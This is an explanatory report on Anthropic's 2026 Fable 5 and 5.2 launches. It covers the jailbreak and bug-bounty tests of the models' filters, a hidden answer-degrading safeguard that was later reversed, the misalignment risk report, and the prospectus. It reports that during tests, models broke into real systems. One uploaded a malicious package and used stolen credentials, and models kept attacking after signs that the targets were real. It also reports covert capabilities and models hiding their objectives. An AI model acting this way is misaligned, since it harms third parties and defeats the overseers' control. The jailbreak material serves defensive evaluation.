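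Other filters screen for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to find attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic can lift one set of filters for vetted users and keep the others in place. Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 for security work. Under a separate program announced at the launch, a small number of life scientists would get Fable 5 with the cybersecurity filters but without the biology and chemistry filters.

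### How the filters held up under attack

Anthropic expected its cybersecurity filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not claim they were unbreakable. It worried most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. The table shows the main tests it reported before the launch, excluding government testing.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
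|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run, with the option to back up after a block | Completed 5 percent of the tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
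| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days adapting one method, about five more on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | Single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks | The model complied with none of the harmful requests |

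The automated attacker's results give the best comparison with earlier safeguards. It completed 73 percent of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57 percent against Opus 4.8, each with its standard filters. Anthropic chose tasks that models of this level could usually do, so a failure most likely meant that the safeguards had worked. But the tasks were short and mostly simple. Anthropic had also used automated attackers to train the filters, which may have made them better at stopping this kind of attacker than at stopping an inventive person.

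In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. The system card shows that the testers attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe. Far fewer people attacked Fable 5. Bug bounty participants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which would help a serious attacker.

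The unnamed partner's result shows that the filters stopped well-known jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a new jailbreak for single requests within a few hours and was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic also ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 with no attempt to evade the filters. The filters flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model often worked on an attack for some time before they stopped it.

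Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a gap in Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on both models on June 12, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

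*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic therefore regarded the bypass as minor, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The bypass fits Anthropic's prediction that people would find narrow jailbreaks, but the company had to fix this one after the model was already on sale.

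### "Both safely and quickly"

Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly". It said they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

A classifier of this kind blocks requests that look more suspicious than a set cutoff. A lower cutoff stops more attacks but also more harmless work. A more precise classifier could miss fewer attacks and block less harmless work, but it takes longer to build. Anthropic launched before it had one, set the cutoff low and promised to improve the precision later. It called the result a larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch, meaning that the system blocks a wider band of probably harmless requests. By Anthropic's account, launching early inconvenienced customers but did not weaken the protection.

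The 5 percent figure alone can't show how well the filters work. Suppose that 100 of one million sessions are malicious, and the filters interrupt 40,000 sessions, or 4 percent, including 99 of the malicious ones. One attack gets through, and 39,901 harmless sessions are interrupted. If a higher cutoff interrupted only 10,000 sessions but missed ten attacks, the company would look more considerate to its customers while letting through ten times as many attacks. An average also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. A biologist would trigger the filters far more often than a novelist.

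Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" in a post (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The hurry also limited what Anthropic knew about its safeguards at launch. The UK institute had not finished its tests, and Anthropic listed the private bug bounty's short duration as a reason for caution. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards only in the month before launch. It left a fuller analysis of the remaining risk from new biological weapons to a later risk report. With more time, Anthropic might have made the same decision, but it would have had better evidence for it.

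Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could". The launch came just over a week after Anthropic's confidential share filing. According to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, an unnamed administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

### The safeguard users could not see

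In the launch announcement, Anthropic said its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever one triggered. The 319-page system card described another safeguard, for requests about building frontier language models, such as how to design AI chips or systems that spread a training run over many machines. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and the card's original text, quoted by Willison (2026) the day after the launch, said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

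*Behold Mythos!* reproduces Anthropic's list of methods. The company could alter the user's prompt, retrain a small part of the model, or use steering vectors, which change the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that these methods would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

Anthropic justified the restriction on safety grounds, saying it feared that its model would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also work against people who ignored the terms.

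Many critics objected most to the secrecy. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem was hard, the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened the reply. The safeguard could therefore damage trust in far more than the 0.03 percent of traffic it affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an essay that also looks for reasonable justifications for the policy, reports that many in the field felt they could never trust Fable 5 with their research.

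Others objected to the restriction itself, which would protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called Anthropic "anti-science", and in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticized it for applying its safety policies unevenly. Jeremy Howard pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it hindered others from doing.

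Anthropic ended the secrecy on June 10 and corrected the system card on June 11. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they do for cybersecurity, and that programmers receive a reason for the refusal. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company said a visible safeguard has to be robust, and so takes longer to build, because users can probe it by watching which requests set it off. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which had allowed it to "ship quickly with very few false positives". The company called this the wrong tradeoff, apologized, and warned that users might now see more false positives.

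The correction addressed the objection to secrecy but left the restriction in place. The episode also shows the value and limits of a system card. Outsiders would have struggled to detect a slight weakening in 0.03 percent of traffic, so they depended on Anthropic to disclose it. After it did, public criticism led it to change the policy within two days. The corrected card records the change but replaces the original description of the safeguard, so comparing the two versions requires an older copy or quotations such as Willison's.

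### Better safeguards or a lower bar

If the safeguards matured between April and June, Anthropic did roughly what it had said it would. It put blocking filters on Opus models before it released Fable 5, and its automated attacker had much less success against the new filters. The filters also cover more than Anthropic planned in April, when it intended to block clearly forbidden uses and most high-risk requests, such as those for exploits. By June it was also blocking many requests that could serve defense as easily as attack, including searches for software flaws.

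There is also evidence that the standard became easier to meet. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had been waiting for safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". It also said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone could use them at scale. These statements are compatible, since a reliable safeguard need not be perfect. But without a figure from April, nobody can tell whether a 5 percent success rate for an automated attacker would have met the standard in April.

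Three days after the launch, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This is a marginal risk argument, which sets a different standard from reliably preventing misuse. If rivals' models are easy to misuse, a new model can be just as easy to misuse and still meet the marginal risk standard.

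Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons in May, between the two decisions. In April, it had conceded that, on a very literal reading of the February version, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave expert-backed teams significant help by making them more productive, and said it would probably revise the text.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold under the new wording, which requires a model that can replace a world-leading specialist. The company still thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which comes close to the significant help described in February. The old wording would not necessarily have stopped the launch, since the policy called for wider protections in such a case and Anthropic added them anyway. But under the new wording,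 the company could launch without declaring that its model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic clearly improved its cybersecurity filters, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that it relaxed its cybersecurity standard. In biology, it added stricter filters but also raised the level of ability that counts as crossing the threshold. It is less clear what became of the head start that Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders. The organizations that joined on June 2 had one week before the public launch. By then, according to ERP Today, finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty, and the delays came from verifying, disclosing and fixing them. If Anthropic had made the release depend on that work, it would have needed to show how many of the dangerous flaws its partners had fixed.

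The best evidence on whether the safeguards matured or Anthropic lowered its standard would be a release standard written down before the June tests, and only Anthropic could produce one. If Anthropic decided in April or May what success rate it would accept, and the filters then met it, the safeguards matured. If it chose the standard after seeing the results or fixing a launch date, Anthropic may have lowered the standard.

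Outsiders could learn more from a test of the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 filters on the same model with the same attackers, because the published comparison changes both the model and the filters. They could also track false alarms and successful attacks as Anthropic makes the filters less intrusive. If false alarms fall and attackers do no better, the technology is improving, but if attackers succeed more often, Anthropic is accepting more risk to please its customers. The 30 days of stored traffic should help Anthropic estimate how many real attacks got past the filters, and it could publish that estimate without revealing how the attacks worked.

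## Claude Fable 5.2: how the risk of a November 2026 launch was argued

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, ten days before its share listing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as in June. The public gets a version with filters that build on those of Fable 5, and vetted organizations get a less restricted version of the same underlying model.

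Filters protect against customers who want to do harm, but they do much less to stop the model from taking harmful actions itself while working inside Anthropic, or from speeding up AI research so much that it threatens international security. Anthropic's full argument about these two dangers is in its August 2026 risk report, which covers the company's models as of July 15. Each later system card describes how a new model changes that assessment, as Anthropic explains in the card for Fable 5.1, published on September 1. Anyone who wants to examine the November decision therefore has to start with a 186-page report on the models of almost four months earlier, then read the later cards.

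### Eight claims about misalignment

A model is misaligned when its behavior departs from what its developer intended. Anthropic worries most about misalignment in a model that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on its own and hide what it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that this danger is small, based on eight claims.

| Claim | What Anthropic asserts | What the claim is for |
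|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limits the damage a misaligned model could do unnoticed |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Covers faults that Anthropic has already found |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Covers a hidden fault that affects the model's behavior in general |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Covers a hidden fault that appears only in some situations |
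| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known faults and from hidden faults that depend on context | Adds a further layer of protection |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from a hidden, pervasive fault | Adds a weaker layer of protection |
| 7 | The analysis covers enough of the ways in which harm could come about | Guards against gaps in the argument |
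| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Covers people who build a fault into a model on purpose |

The argument combines these claims because a catastrophe requires several failures at once. A model must have a harmful tendency and be able to act on it unnoticed, and the safeguards must fail. Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against a hidden, pervasive fault, so in that case the argument depends most on the fault being very unlikely.

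Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a hidden, pervasive fault, a 10 percent chance that such a model could do catastrophic damage covertly, and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk from this kind of fault is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.08 percent.

The other kinds of misalignment add to the total risk. One mistake can also affect several of the numbers at once. A model that is better at hiding its actions than Anthropic believes could also hide its faults during testing. If the true figures were 10, 50 and 40 percent, the risk would be 2 percent, which is 25 times the estimate.

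Anthropic supports the claim that hidden, pervasive faults are very unlikely with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, these models' particular training, and the results of its alignment assessment. It says each alone makes such faults only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a very strong case, provided they don't share a weakness. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them would weaken at least two of the four, since the current assessment and much of the experience with earlier models come from tests. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

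Readers can follow this structure and challenge it by proposing a route to catastrophe that Anthropic left out or pointing to published test results that contradict a claim. But they can't inspect the training processes or the company's internal use of its models, so they have to take much of the evidence about hidden faults and safeguards on trust. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors of reasoning but is hardly an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

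The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 had "somewhat stronger covert capabilities" than earlier models and was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Both findings weaken the first claim in the table. Anthropic still kept the August rating because it did not think these abilities raised the overall risk.

### The incidents behind the move from "very low" to "low"

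In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the August report, it raised the rating to "low". Between the two reports, Anthropic learned that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

The company disclosed three such incidents on July 30. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported another on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic then found a fourth incident in its own records while gathering transcripts for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or greater severity.

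In all four of Anthropic's incidents, a model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error left the test environments, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity filters that apply to customers.

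In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

Anthropic raised the rating for an unusual reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that the incidents had made it less certain. This is sensible, because a long argument can miss something even when every step looks sound, and an unexpected break-in suggests that the tests behind the steps predict real behavior less well than Anthropic had thought.

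The evidence became more worrying after the August report. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic withdrew that account and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

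The company also conceded that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This admission bears directly on the risk report, because the alignment assessment is one of the four supports for the report's claim about hidden, pervasive faults. However, Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other models or tried to conceal its actions. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence of recklessness, which Anthropic already knew about, than of a secret aim.

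Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these figures may not apply to real systems, because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

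Anthropic kept the risk rating at "low" for the November launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the system card. Outsiders can judge part of the evidence because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. They have to trust the company's search of its other transcripts, although METR has an agreement to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

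The August report also disclosed a lapse in the protections against biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security readers, notes that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, which led it to also raise its rating for known weapons. Outsiders could not easily have found the gap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

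### What it means to double the pace of research

In assessing autonomy risks, Anthropic also asks whether its models have begun to automate AI research. The September card defines the danger as systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development, energy or AI.

Anthropic revised the threshold for AI research in April and again in July 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on its study of Anthropic, summarizes the July version in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

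- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles the improvement in a year. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate produces two years' progress in one, an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

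Reaching that rate also takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Capabilities depend on the computing power used for training and on the efficiency of the methods. If each supplies half of the yearly growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must improve three times as fast to double total growth. Improving them requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If, as a simplification, these matter equally, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Cotra puts the required speedup at four to nine times, and thinks it may now be about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

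So large claims about productivity don't settle the question. In June, Anthropic reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from similar figures that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, doubling labor would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast in the example above.

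Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, in Appendix A of its policy, apply only to models that cross this threshold. A finding that a model had crossed it could therefore delay the launch, depending on what Anthropic's rivals were doing.

### What Anthropic offered as evidence

METR had already criticized the argument in Anthropic's February risk report. Its May review agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but said the report did not establish this (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before fully automating it.

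By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, according to Webull.

The public version of the August report stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was below its threshold, without learning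 that it might already have reached it.

In the September card, Anthropic gave two reasons for finding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, the same two it said it had used for Mythos 5. It had not observed "a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The second reason does not rule out a crossing, because in Cotra's summary of the policy, a model can meet the threshold by speeding people up without replacing any of them. The first reason is narrower than the policy, because the threshold also covers an acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed.

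Later in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so outsiders can't reproduce it, and any errors in the ratings would affect the result.

The estimate shows a steep change, but the share of work that Claude leads doesn't directly measure how much faster the work goes. If the 26 percent that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise and correct what it does.

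In its late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That is consistent with the private August estimate of just below two. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

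On November 5, four days before the launch, METR published the most detailed outside study of the question. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview employees, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). During the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

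Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

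The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would come from that error.

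| Time and source in 2026 | Estimated pace compared with the earlier rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August, public risk report | Below 2 | Anthropic's overall judgment |
| August, private risk report | Just below 2, plausibly above it | Anthropic's central estimate |
| November, METR's review of the August report | 1.97 | One leading indicator |
| Late September, Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate, as Mowshowitz relates it |
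| November, METR's assessment | 1.9 | AECI scores of Anthropic's models |
| November, METR's assessment | 1.4 | AECI scores with all developers' models |

After also considering evidence beyond the index, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 times or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain, and it thought other causes had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

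The finding applies to tasks with clear answers, such as programming problems that a computer can check. Much of research has less clear answers, and a model that improves quickly on tests may improve more slowly at choosing which experiment to run. But Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress in capabilities, and progress on tests is the easiest part of that to measure.

### Whether the model had crossed the threshold

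In the Fable 5.2 system card, Anthropic again judged that its model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz accepted the card's conclusions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but rejected this one. He titled his section on it "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", using Anthropic's name for the danger from automated research. His objection begins with METR's estimate of 1.9 times, published only days earlier, which METR said could be as high as three.

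The system card did include an outside view from METR, recorded on September 23, about five weeks before METR finished its work at Anthropic. METR (2026) based its observations on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" and thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. For METR's broader understanding, it refers readers to the November assessment, which drew on far more internal information.

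The same caution applies to the September card, in which Anthropic said that METR's findings were consistent with its own. METR (2026) had based its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. In both cases METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Because METR relied mostly on Anthropic's data, its agreement with the company is weaker confirmation than the word "external" suggests.

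METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. METR also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Because a model can cross such a threshold without being likely to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's rating of the risk as low could be right even if its finding on the threshold was wrong.

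Much of the disagreement comes down to how one reads the second condition. METR's central estimate implies an increase of 0.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI alone raised the pace to about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old rate.

This falls short of the "AI-attributable 2×" in Anthropic's September card, which would require a total pace of 2.25 times the old rate if AI still caused 80 percent of the increase. Cotra, however, reads the policy as requiring that the overall pace double and that the acceleration plausibly be due to AI. METR's rounded estimate of about two meets that standard, and she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

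Both readings are uncertain because METR's interval runs from well below two to well above it. Anthropic could defend a finding that the evidence was inconclusive, but a confident finding that the model had not crossed the threshold is harder to defend, particularly since the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects. Anthropic had told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and METR had found nothing that would obviously keep the pace from rising.

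Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then relies on a general impression, though he thinks most of its decisions are good. In one biology exercise for the November card, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that this fell short of the threshold for new biological weapons, but asked what number would have reached it. The research threshold does have a number, but Anthropic could make it easier to check by also specifying the index, the baseline period, how long the acceleration must last and how to subtract causes other than AI.

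### The evidence Anthropic withheld

An outsider can follow METR's reasoning about the AECI and recalculate what its published figures imply for the threshold. Repeating the whole analysis is harder because some of the scores come from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 in the card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models and rose to 1.9 once the calculation included more internal models. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

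The rest of the case depends much more on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, which is what the second condition of the threshold requires. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

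METR cautions that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing it would let other specialists try to settle the dispute, though they might not succeed.

Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is credible, since data showing how a company doubled its pace could help a rival do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how far each one serves either purpose. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the full report. If they kept it confidential, they could examine the evidence for the threshold decision without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

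## Anthropic's prospectus: what investors are told about safety and delay

In November, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might soon cross its own threshold for automated research. A company must file a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. In the United States, the prospectus is part of Form S-1, a registration statement filed with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19.

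A prospectus, unlike a system card, is written for investors. They want to know how a safety problem could cost the company money and how much the company would give up for safety. Anthropic had to answer these questions while persuading investors to buy.

### The warnings

The risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong, fill about 90 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company fear that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus mentions this danger only briefly and in the passive voice, which leaves open whether the company shares the fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more direct, putting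 the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic calls its safeguards incomplete and possibly outdated, and says they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also says its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other weapons.

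Anthropic also warns investors about the evidence it uses to judge its models. The models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Such measurements are one of the main supports for the August risk report's claim that severe hidden faults are very unlikely, and that support could weaken as the models improve.

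Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the victims would bear much of the loss, because Anthropic could not pay for it either.

### What the company says about delay

The S-1 describes a release process in which safety decisions can reduce sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a group called the Frontier Red Team studies whether each model could help cyberattackers before it is released. Anthropic decides case by case, and may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use based on its assessments. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight.

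Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, so another delay was a real possibility. But because Anthropic decides case by case, investors have little basis for predicting the next delay, and members of the public have little basis for knowing when Anthropic owes them one. Mowshowitz concluded that the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

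Safety is also part of what Anthropic sells. On the cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic calls its unusual governance "consistent with our commitment" to safe and responsible AI. The State of AI, a publication on the industry, argues that warnings about existential risk have long distinguished the company from competitors and helped its brand. The same commitment can drive customers away. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic discusses in the S-1 problems with data retention on Fable, whose traffic it stores for 30 days, and he lists the issue among the reasons the company struggled in the third quarter.

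The most important passages for future launches concern "closing the loop". In the June paper that called for an option to slow down, Anthropic used the phrase for a future in which AI agents can build and train new models themselves. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, closing the loop is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

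These positions are compatible if Anthropic wants a slowdown only when everyone joins it, which is how Mowshowitz reads the S-1. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company without waiting for others, but it wants the other measures for pacing AI development to apply across the industry. For investors, this means that Anthropic does not plan to pause alone.

In the first amendment to its S-1, filed on November 2, Anthropic said it may soon cross its threshold for automated research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains this as progress fast enough to trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on this threshold, so an investor could read the statement both as news that the plan is working and as a warning that a delay may follow.

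Anthropic could afford a short delay. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September. If the payments were spread evenly, about $17 billion would fall due over 90 days. Mowshowitz put the company's money on hand at $131 billion before the offering, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. It would also keep earning revenue from its existing models.

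A long pause would be much harder. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so it has already promised to pay for growth that only better models are likely to bring.

### The Pentagon dispute

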